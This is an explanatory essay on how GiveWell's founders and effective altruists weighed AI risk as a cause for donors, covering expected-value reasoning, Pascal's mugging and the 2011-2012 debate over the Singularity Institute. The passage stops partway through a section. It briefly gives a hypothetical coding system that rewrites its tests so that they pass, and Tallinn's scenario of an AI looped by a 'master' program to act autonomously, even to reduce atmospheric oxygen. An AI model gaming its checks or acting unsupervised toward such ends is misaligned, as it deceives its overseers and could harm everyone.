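# How GiveWell's founders and other effective altruists came to treat AI risk as a cause for donors

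## GiveWell, effective altruism and the idea of a cause area

GiveWell is a US nonprofit that researches charities and advises donors on where their money will do the most good. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch it in 2007. It became known for demanding strong evidence and for recommending charities that hand out mosquito nets and malaria medicine. Open Philanthropy, which started as a project inside GiveWell, was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has become one of the largest funders of AI safety, the effort to stop advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm.

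It is not obvious how the second could have come out of the first. Researchers can compare villages that have nets with villages that don't, and count the deaths. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. Yet some of the same people did both jobs, Karnofsky above all: he co-founded GiveWell, then led Open Philanthropy, and left it in April 2024. (He now works for the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). His early views on AI risk long predate that job.)

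### How GiveWell picks charities

GiveWell starts with programmes, such as net distribution, and only then looks for charities that run them well. *Process for Identifying Top Charities* (2025) describes how researchers briefly review many programmes, drop most of them and study the rest in depth. In its first year GiveWell read 59 applications from charities in global health and development, and in 2009 its staff went through the websites of more than 300 organisations. In the cases they had seen, rigorous evidence that a programme improves lives came from academic studies and never from a charity's evaluation of itself. *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* explains that GiveWell used to look for charities with convincing data of their own but no longer expected to find any soon.

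A programme must then meet GiveWell's standards for evidence, cost-effectiveness and room for more funding. GiveWell wants rigorous studies, ideally several, whose results should apply where the charity works. Its staff also check the charity's records to see whether it delivers the programme as well as the researchers did in the studies.

Cost-effectiveness is the amount of good done per dollar. GiveWell's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the cost of getting preventive malaria medicine to one child at about $7, and the average cost of saving a life, across grants to its top charities in 2022–2024, at around $4,500. Saving a life costs much more than providing the medicine because most children who take it would have survived without it. If both figures described the same programme, roughly 640 children would need the medicine for each death averted. GiveWell advises donors not to take such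 estimates literally. Its researchers use them to spot large differences between programmes, and *Our Criteria* (2012) already said that GiveWell placed only limited weight on them.

A charity has room for more funding if it can put additional donations to good use. Even a charity with an excellent record may lack it, and GiveWell has more than once withdrawn a recommendation for that reason. Its researchers therefore assess specific uses of money rather than nets in general. For instance, they ask whether paying for a 2023 net distribution in the Nigerian states of Benue, Plateau and Zamfara was a good buy, given the local burden of malaria and the cost of delivery there. GiveWell also requires charities to accept public scrutiny, including the publication of bad news.

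For its top charities, GiveWell also prefers a high likelihood of significant impact to a lower likelihood of enormous impact, a condition it spelled out in August 2022. Almost any project to prevent an AI catastrophe would fail that condition. GiveWell's staff acknowledge that there may be many better giving opportunities that don't meet their criteria or that they have never come across. Still, the method has attracted a great deal of money. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in its 2025 reporting year.

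### Effective altruism and the choice of a cause

GiveWell developed alongside effective altruism, a loose movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. *Effective Altruism*, an AFP explainer published by The Standard, traces the movement's roots to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives in distant countries, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encouraged people to give at least 10 percent of their income to fight global poverty. The movement now has three main causes: global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, the risk of worldwide harm. Its interest in AI owes much to a related online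 community, the rationalists, who gathered around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

A cause area is a problem, such as malaria or AI risk, that a funder chooses to work on before choosing particular charities. Most donors never make this choice deliberately and give to what they know or what has touched them. Effective altruists think the choice matters more than anything that follows it, and GiveWell's research shows why. Its staff studied programmes for poor people in the United States and abroad, and found no American programme that compared well with their international ones on evidence and cost. On these findings, a donor who chose American poverty and then searched carefully for the best charity would still have done less good than one who chose poverty abroad. In *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) wrote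 that the choice of sector could be the "dominant determinant" of how effective a donor's giving is. He added that his view of the most promising cause had changed as he learned more.

Karnofsky also saw drawbacks to keeping every cause open. A funder who will consider anything has trouble comparing projects consistently and may end up giving on a whim, while a specialist gets to know the people in a field and learns from its failures. He still judged the advantages to be greater, at least for a funder new to giving.

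Coefficient Giving (2025) compares causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little money it already attracts, and tractability is how far extra funding helps. The organisation's example is lead exposure, which by its figures causes around a million deaths a year, comparable to tuberculosis or malaria. Before 2024, lead exposure drew only $10–15 million a year from philanthropists, under 1 percent of the funding for either disease. There was also a sign of progress in Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found lead in turmeric, the food regulator acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent.

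These criteria do not require a randomised trial, and a problem can score well on all of them even when there is little evidence for any particular remedy. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative when the goal is to make a rare disaster less likely. For such causes, its staff rely on intermediate goals and rank projects by judgement. The lead example therefore makes the method look a little more reliable than it is for these causes, because lead in blood is easy to measure.

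### Expected value, existential risk and alignment

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each v is the value of an outcome and each p its probability. Suppose one grant will certainly save one life, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives and otherwise does nothing. The expected value of the first is one life and of the second five. A donor who goes by expected value alone will choose the long shot, knowing that it will probably achieve nothing.

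Karnofsky accepted this kind of reasoning up to a point. In June 2010 he wrote a short blog post about the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on AI risk and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit*, he said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, or one expected death, if he had high confidence in the numbers. But he objected to acting on a probability that nobody had any serious basis for estimating.

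An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, while one that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. The philosopher Nick Beckstead calculated in the same comment thread that lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, counting only the roughly seven billion people then alive. A few days earlier, another reader had argued that a charity which lowered existential risk even slightly would do more good than the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed that this was literally true, but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities above all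 others. He had not heard any proposal for directly reducing such risks that convinced him it would improve humanity's chances by more than a negligible amount.

The alignment problem is the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue what its designers intend. For example, a company that wants working software might train a coding system by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests. The system could collect the same reward by rewriting the tests so that everything passes. In a coding assistant this is a nuisance, and a programmer who notices can fix it. The people who fund alignment research worry about systems so capable that nobody could correct the mistake.

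### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

In September 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm for projects of any form in any sector. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) said it would get about 25 percent of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had promised in advance. He wanted to escape two constraints. GiveWell had been ruling out charities outside the areas it had declared beforehand. It also could never tell a charity how much money a recommendation would bring, so it could recommend only groups able to use almost any amount. Karnofsky also wanted to help people who gave more than $1 million a year, since such donors tend to fund whole projects.

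Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were already donors of that kind. They had set up a foundation, Good Ventures, and planned to give away most of their wealth in their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. In June 2012, Karnofsky (2012) announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations would work "as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped, while remaining separate legal entities.

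That summer, in a paper for a board meeting on 9 August, GiveWell's staff also told the board that they would not find enough outstanding opportunities if they kept insisting on "proven cost-effective" ones, and that they were considering relaxing both requirements. They maintained that the pressure to change had built up independently of Good Ventures, and noted that they had been thinking about funding projects as early as February 2011. The date gives the claim some support, since it falls before Tuna joined the board. But serving very large donors was one of the two declared aims of GiveWell Labs, so it is hard to separate the change in GiveWell's method from the change in the donors it served.

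By 2014 the new work looked so different from the old that Karnofsky wanted another name for it. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project that August. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014) that it was still a brand rather than an organisation. Its staff formally belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

The legal separation took effect on 1 June 2017. GiveWell reported that Open Philanthropy's new company paid it $2.65 million for the project's assets and that 15 employees moved across. Karnofsky, who was one of them, stepped down as GiveWell's co-executive director. His reasons for the split, given in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017), were largely about reputation. People who knew GiveWell misunderstood what Open Philanthropy was looking for, and he did not want its more debatable grants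 to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. Open Philanthropy had by then shifted its emphasis from evidence-backed charities to important, neglected and tractable causes, and often sought the largest possible gains. It most recently changed its name in November 2025, as it sought to advise many more donors besides Good Ventures.

| From | Name | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | GiveWell Labs | A research arm of GiveWell |
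| June 2012 | GiveWell Labs | Joint work of GiveWell and Good Ventures |
| August 2014 | Open Philanthropy Project | A shared brand, with staff at GiveWell or Good Ventures |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy Project, later Open Philanthropy | An independent company |
| November 2025 | Coefficient Giving | The same organisation, with more outside donors |

The two organisations remain close. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's, according to a page GiveWell (2017) keeps up to date. Coefficient Giving also funds GiveWell's recommendations. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) presents the $1 billion as a one-off surge.

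### Whether GiveWell has recommended an AI charity

As far as its published record shows, GiveWell has never recommended an AI charity. In 2010 Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and in 2012 he rejected it at much greater length. GiveWell's current rules would exclude an AI charity before any assessment, because a top charity must run one of its priority programmes for the global poor. GiveWell is not looking for AI charities either. *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) lists 60 researchers in 11 teams, which cover global health and development and their shared research needs. GiveWell tells donors that it has not made other cause areas a priority, partly because it lacks the staff and partly because it thinks an individual donor can do a lot of good through health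 programmes in poorer countries.

Coefficient Giving dates its funding of AI safety from 2015, but Open Philanthropy did not separate from GiveWell until June 2017. For about two years, people on GiveWell's payroll were very probably choosing AI grants, mostly for Good Ventures to pay for, though this is an inference from the dates and from what Karnofsky said about the staff in 2014. GiveWell never included those grants in its list of top charities, which it had kept separate from the Labs work since 2011. A donor who followed GiveWell's recommendations throughout would have continued to fund global health and poverty programmes.

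### The main positions

People disagree about whether donors should fund work on AI risk. Some want documented evidence that a donation produces a result, and distrust large numbers that rest on guesses. Advocates of high-risk philanthropy reply that a funder can do more good by backing many projects that will probably fail, provided a few succeed on a great scale. Others argue that if humanity could last for a very long time, preventing its extinction protects far more people than any health programme can reach. Some supporters think the case does not need this argument, because an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, and a modest probability of that would justify the spending. Some critics doubt the probabilities, some doubt that donations lower the risk, and some think it wrong to put a speculative danger ahead of children who are dying of malaria now.

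## The argument against trusting rough estimates of expected value

In 2010 Karnofsky refused to act on a probability that nobody had any serious basis for estimating. He developed that refusal into a general argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for donors who relied on numbers even more heavily than GiveWell did. Some of them would prioritize charities that work to prevent human extinction, however small the chance of success.

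He called their method "explicit expected value". A donor multiplies several figures, many of them guesses, to estimate the good done per dollar. The donor admits that the answer is rough but thinks it as likely to be too low as too high, and so uses it unadjusted. Karnofsky's example was a discussion of Deworm the World by Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can. The charity supports the treatment of parasitic worms in Kenya and India, and spent about 74 percent of its money on that work. One published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year, which is roughly a year of healthy life. Crouch reasoned that even if the charity's other spending achieved nothing, the cost would be $3.40 ÷ 0.74, or about $4.60. He considered that still very good, so he thought donors could recommend the charity without looking into the other spending. Karnofsky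 wanted to know how reliable the $3.40 was.

### Why a rough number should count for less

Karnofsky disliked this method long before he had a mathematical argument against it. Suppose a passer-by can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Going by the estimates alone, the passer-by should let the child drown and fund the research.

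He also thought the method discouraged people from checking their estimates. Donors who believe that one programme is far better than all the others will find it hard to justify paying for a sceptical study of it, even when they have very little evidence for their belief. Charities would have no reason to be open, because their managers would do best to pick the programme with the highest theoretical value and publish nothing that might lower it.

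His clearest example was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, although its average is lower. Karnofsky found a formula for this on BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers:

adjusted rating = (v × R + m × C) ÷ (v + m)

Here v is the number of reviews, R is their average, C is the average across the whole site, and m is a number chosen by the site's owners, who had set it at 10. C was 3.66, so in effect every beer started with ten reviews of 3.66. With the same values of m and C, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97, and the older one would score 4.70.

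The owners gave no reason for choosing 10. Karnofsky believed that they had once used a larger number, and that little-known beers rose sharply in the rankings when they lowered it. The problem is harder for charities, because nobody knows the average value of a donation, or whether a deworming charity should be grouped with other deworming charities, all health charities or charities in general.

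### The Bayesian adjustment

Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky used two bell curves. One is the prior, which describes what a donor expects before seeing the estimate. It has mean m₀ and standard deviation (a measure of spread) s₀. The other describes the estimate, m₁, whose error has standard deviation s₁. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for him.

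Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Here it amounts to multiplying the two curves together. The product is another bell curve, and it peaks at the value of t that makes this sum smallest:

(t − m₀)²/s₀² + (t − m₁)²/s₁²

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for t gives

adjusted mean = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

This is the average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). A precise estimate has a small variance, so it gets a large weight.

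In Karnofsky's charts the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is always 10. Zero stands for an average use of the money, and 1 for a use one standard deviation better. The formula gives these results for errors of different sizes:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

All four estimates are unbiased, meaning they are as likely to be too high as too low. The donor should still take the most precise one nearly at face value and almost ignore the roughest.

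### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates an expected-value calculation. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. Nobody would believe him, but a donor who simply multiplies probability by value would conclude that paying is worthwhile if the stranger named enough victims, however small the probability.

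Karnofsky applied the formula to it. The prior again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that paying is worth X, but the claim is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so its error also has a standard deviation of X. Then

adjusted mean = (0/1 + X/X²) ÷ (1/1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

If X is 1, the adjusted mean is 0.5. If X is 10, it is 10/101, or about 0.1, and if X is 1,000, it is about 0.001. The adjusted mean is highest at X = 1 and falls as the claim gets bigger, so no claim this rough can raise it above 0.5. Karnofsky liked this result because it matched his instinct to worry more about a stranger who threatened one person than about one who threatened billions.

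It also shows why he distrusted rules of thumb for being cautious. If a donor assumes a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless and X is a million, the expected value is still 100, whereas the Bayesian adjustment puts it at about one millionth.

Karnofsky extended the model in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, which GiveWell posted that November. Suppose K independent, equally rough estimates agree on X. Combining them reduces the error to X/√K, and the adjusted mean becomes KX/(X² + K), which peaks at √K/2. Four estimates raise the maximum from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. In practice, estimates tend to share data and assumptions, so they are rarely independent. Karnofsky concluded that donors with poor information should check a charity's story from as many angles as possible instead of refining one number. His case was helped by the serious faults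 GiveWell's staff had already found in a leading set of published cost-effectiveness figures for aid programmes.

### Testing the result

The general point that rough estimates deserve less weight is hard to dispute. The claim that a bigger estimate should count for less is much stronger, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone.

The adjusted mean peaks and then falls only if the error grows quickly with the claim. If the error stays at 3 whatever the claim, the adjusted mean is X/10 and rises without limit. Toby Ord, commenting on the November post, doubted that the error should grow as fast as X and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. With X/2, the peak moves to X = 2 and doubles in height. With the square root, the peak vanishes because the formula becomes X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky replied that when someone makes a back-of-the-envelope estimate,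 the chance that the right answer is "nothing special" stays about the same however large the estimate is, which is the case when the error is proportional to X.

The shape of the prior matters too. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, pointed out in a comment on the GiveWell post that a normal distribution puts the odds of a charity being four standard deviations above the mean at one in tens of thousands, and seven above at one in hundreds of billions. But vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones, and the campaign against smallpox and the new crops of the Green Revolution did better than almost anyone would have predicted. A donor with a normal prior could not believe in these successes even after they happened, because a hoax would always seem more likely.

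Shulman added what he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". Astronomers have spent a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades tracking about 90 percent of the asteroids large enough to cause an extinction like the dinosaurs'. If humanity has a long future, that work was immensely cost-effective. But a normal prior all but rules out work that cost-effective, so anyone who holds such a prior must conclude that humanity has no long future. Shulman thought it absurd that someone could learn this by reasoning alone.

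Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved. He defended a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and said the same analysis would apply. Calculation shows that it applies only in part. A later essay, *on priors*, also favours the log-normal for charitable programmes, along with the Pareto distribution, another with a long tail.

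Measure the good a donation does against a typical donation, on a scale of powers of ten. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of donations do between a tenth and ten times as much good as the typical one. Now a charity claims to do a million times as much, which is 6 on this scale, with an error of 2, or a factor of 100 in either direction. The formula gives

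adjusted mean of the logarithm = (0/1 + 6/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.2

with a variance of 0.8. The median value is therefore 10^1.2, or about 16 times the typical donation. The mean is higher because a few very large possibilities pull it up. It is 10^(1.2 + 0.8 × 1.151), or about 132, where 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of 10. The mean of the prior was about 14. So the donor should divide the claim by roughly 7,600, which is a massive discount, and should still value this charity at about nine times the average. A charity that claimed a trillion times the typical value, with the same error, would come out higher still, at about 2,100.

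Karnofsky's pattern returns if the error on this scale grows with the claim. If the error is 6 for the claim of a million and 12 for the claim of a trillion, the adjusted means drop to about 19 and 17. The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether a larger number makes it any less likely that the charity is ordinary. It clearly doesn't when the number comes from a mugger who can name any number he likes. It is less clear when the number comes from a researcher who bases it on something solid, such as the number of people alive, and guesses at a different part of the calculation.

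Karnofsky thought most priors would lead to his conclusions, provided that the chance of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises, but he said he hadn't proved it.

Other readers objected to the model itself. Karnofsky had also posted the August essay, *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum. Yudkowsky commented there on a chart in which the prior and the estimate hardly overlapped. He wrote that someone in that position should notice that at least one of them must be wrong, instead of averaging them. Another reader answered that the charts were only illustrations. Ron Noble complained that when an estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, a donor who thinks a charity might be the best ever must also give more credence to its being the worst ever. Karnofsky replied that this doesn't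 happen with a log-normal distribution.

None of this changed his mind. He had said from the start that he trusted his informal objections more than his formula. He called the model an illustration of his views rather than a proof, so refuting the mathematics would not have refuted his position. That position rested more on the historical claim that many actions would have looked enormously valuable in a rough estimate, but few of them worked out. The claim is plausible, but he gave no count of such cases.

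### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Ord had a more basic complaint, that Karnofsky's August post confused the goal of maximising expected value, which few people in this debate rejected, with a careless way of calculating it. Amodei replied in the comments on the GiveWell blog that the goal was fine, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs was very often a bad way to reach it. He compared this method to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth.

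Three years later Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to clarify what he had meant by contrasting two bets. In one, a person wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads. In the other, the person wins $100 if a little-known company goes public. The person guesses that the chance of this is 60 percent, then lowers the guess to 50 percent to be careful. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but a poor record as an investor would be a reason to doubt the bet on the company, but not the coin flip.

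Karnofsky objected to a particular chain of reasoning, in which someone feels too unsure to put a probability below one in a million, multiplies that by 10⁵⁰ future lives, and concludes that a donation will save 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. This person has gone from confusion to near-certainty without learning anything. Karnofsky said he did not oppose long shots, and had always seen GiveWell as one. He also did not want people to treat every uncertain probability as tiny. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would still refuse the stranger in the street. He also wrote that a donor who knew the people and the issues well enough could be justified in funding a charity with a very small estimated chance of success, including one that worked to prevent extinction.

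(His examples in that piece use medians, because very fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. The choice matters. In the log-normal case above the median is 16 and the mean 132, and someone who maximises expected value has to go by the mean.)

Karnofsky gave the broader version of this view in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means building one model of a decision, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, the opinion of experts and the record of similar projects, and weighing their conclusions. A weak perspective gets little weight, however extreme its conclusion. Karnofsky called this "sandboxing". By his reasoning, a weak argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty should influence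 a donor no more than a weak argument that it is ten times as promising.

His main example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker starts by estimating the lives each would save per dollar. He halves the vaccine charity's estimate for weak evidence and halves it again for doubts about its competence, which leaves a quarter. He cuts the space charity's estimate by 95 percent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75 percent for doubts about competence, 80 percent because experts prefer the vaccines and 95 percent because charities of its kind have a worse record. That leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccine charity's, and an estimate that counts the inhabitants of other planets can easily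 be that high. A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses the vaccines, because the reasons that favour them are the ones that deserve confidence.

Karnofsky argued that one mistake can invalidate a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten propositions that together supported paying to have one's body frozen after death, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If one of them really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the calculation is worthless. Karnofsky also thought that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any one dominate. If one component of a forecasting system produced an answer ten billion times larger than the rest, its programmers would look for a bug.

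He listed some drawbacks of cluster thinking. It can give as much weight to "this charity seems better run" as to "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". It is also hard to explain or dispute, because nobody can point to the step where it went wrong. He thought sequence thinking was better for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it makes assumptions visible and can follow them to surprising conclusions, but he preferred cluster thinking for the final decision. Even if he could find no flaw in an argument, someone would have to make it less uncertain to change his mind.

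No rule sets how much weight to give each perspective, so much is left to the funder's judgement. A funder who relies on expert opinion and track record will tend to be late to any cause that is both important and new.

### Tiny probabilities in philosophy

If the probability were tiny and known exactly, Karnofsky would take the bet for $1. Philosophers have asked whether a rational person must take such bets at any price.

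Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known version, a short dialogue called *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in ten quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the one day his wallet is worth.

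In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), Jeffrey Sanford Russell continued the story to see whether allowing for mistakes, much as Karnofsky recommends, would protect Pascal. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The true average is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses the higher figure and the mugger offers what looks like a 50 percent profit, the offer is actually worth about 0.75 of a wallet, and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise far more to make the offer look equally good, so it is worth over 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore refuse the muggers who look most honest and pay those who look least honest, a conclusion Russell admits is bizarre.

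Russell also tries a model in which the errors follow a bell curve in powers of ten. Pascal expects the true probability to be around 10⁻¹⁶, give or take two powers of ten, and his estimates err by about three powers of ten. Russell reports that Pascal should then discount an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225. Under the log-normal arithmetic used earlier, the median is instead about 590 times lower than the estimate, but the mean is about 2.6 times *higher*. On either calculation, a mugger can still persuade Pascal by promising more, because any discount is finite.

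Nick Beckstead, who once worked at GiveWell, and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* why the problem is hard to escape. In their example, someone trades a guaranteed benefit for a 99.9 percent chance of something vastly better, then keeps making the same kind of trade. Each trade looks sensible, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000, and with enough trades it can be as small as one likes. Someone who accepts every trade, and agrees that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, has to prefer the final gamble to the guaranteed benefit. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. The alternatives are to be timid, refusing at some point to accept a very slightly greater risk for an arbitrarily large gain, or to give up the rule about A, B and C. They find all three hard to accept.

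Hayden Wilkinson goes further and defends the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that people who reject it must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability change their choices. Their choices may also depend on remote events that they cannot affect. People can also avoid the reckless option by holding that value has an upper limit, so that no promise can be large enough. Karnofsky thought there might be such a limit, but that would not explain why he trusted a reliable estimate of a tiny probability and not a stranger's word.

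These arguments weaken any claim that a sensible donor can ignore small probabilities. They do little to help a charity whose probability of success is a guess, because they take the probabilities as given. Russell separates the question of whether to ignore small probabilities from the question of whether to trust the estimates. One of his characters imagines people of the 21st century choosing between bed nets and magical machines that might help far more people, and advises them to scale down their estimates if they expect them to be too high.

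### Advocates of AI safety who reject the argument

Many people who want donors to fund work on AI risk reject the argument from tiny probabilities. In his comments on *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had repeatedly told colleagues at the Singularity Institute to stop appealing to a small probability of a large impact. He thought that anyone who couldn't argue for at least a medium probability shouldn't bother. He also thought that people multiplied small probabilities by large impacts to shut down debate, and that listeners were right to become suspicious when they did.

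He did not think the argument described his own position. He believed that machines smarter than humans would very probably have an extremely large impact and that people could do something about it, and he called AI "a screaming emergency". He wrote that any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend at least $10 million a year on making AI safe. The institute, by then called MIRI, made the same point in 2014, when it asked Karnofsky to add a note to his piece on uncertainty saying that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk.

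If those who warn about AI are right about the danger, Pascal's mugging is a poor description of it. People don't consider buying fire insurance a case of Pascal's mugging, even though a house fire is far less likely than Yudkowsky thought an AI catastrophe was. Karnofsky accepted a similar point, that it is a good rule to take precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, even without a precise estimate.

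But even if a disaster is likely, a donation may be very unlikely to prevent it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $1 billion of research would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation would then lower it by about one in 100 million. So small a probability needn't trouble the donor if good evidence supports the one percentage point, just as people willingly pay for a small part of a vaccination campaign, but it is a problem if the one percentage point is itself a guess.

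A LessWrong reader asked Yudkowsky what people should do if they thought the Singularity Institute would probably fail. He said they should look for another project with at least a medium chance of helping and, if they couldn't find one, pick the most competent people working on the problem and gamble on them. Amodei doubted at the time that donors had much to fund. He wrote on the GiveWell blog that most of the extreme technological threats people had proposed were poorly understood and fairly far off, and that he didn't expect ever to face a real choice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that fought poverty. Beckstead didn't think it would be shocking if someone's actions had a very small effect on the risk of extinction. Karnofsky told him that he was sceptical of any charity that claimed even a 1 percent chance of saving the world.

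## GiveWell's 2012 case against funding the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky could not reject the Singularity Institute just by distrusting tiny probabilities, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues did not ask donors to bet on one. He also had to judge their reasoning and competence, which he did in two conversations in 2011 and a long post in May 2012.

### The conversations of 2011

Karnofsky began by interviewing Jasen Murray and others at the institute. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. His colleagues were running a fellowship, trying to publish academic papers and planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as nutrition. They hoped to eventually assemble a team to build a safe AI, which might cost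 several million dollars a year, but they had no immediate plans for spending extra money.

Karnofsky still accepted that AI could do enormous harm or good, but he doubted that the Singularity Institute's work would help. He saw no patents or products and few relevant publications, and suggested that the institute prove itself in a harmless field such as speech recognition or translation. The institute replied that publishing knowledge that helped others build AI could be dangerous.

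They also told him about Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May, with Dario Amodei on the call, and exchanged emails until 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared himself to a man with a terminal disease looking for a cure. Karnofsky thought it was too early to look for a solution, and compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to prevent it. He compared it to a bomb that might not exist, or that might go off when someone tried to defuse it.

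Most of the emails discussed Karnofsky's suggestion that a superhuman AI could work like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the result of each possible action, score the results against the goal, display the best action and stop. Tallinn replied that anyone could add a trivial "master" program that queried the AI for the best action, carried it out and repeated the process. His example was a master program that kept querying the AI for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He thought developers would be tempted to do something like this because waiting for a human wastes time, and because they would want the AI's help in writing better versions of itself.

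Karnofsky agreed that even the version without a master program would be extremely dangerous, since a greedy owner could use it to design weapons. But he thought such an owner would ignore safety research anyway. He expected development teams to use an early AI only in clearly safe ways.

By the end of their exchange, Tallinn gave less than a 1 percent chance that the first superhuman AI would be a tool like Google Maps, have no side effects and never help anyone build a different kind of AI. Karnofsky thought such a tool was by far the most likely form of superhuman AI. He thought it even more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete first, or that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years. Each man thought the other's prediction depended on too many separate things happening.

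### The institute's argument, as Karnofsky restated it

Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong in May 2012. GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but he took sole responsibility for the reasons. He set out the institute's argument in his own words, roughly as follows:

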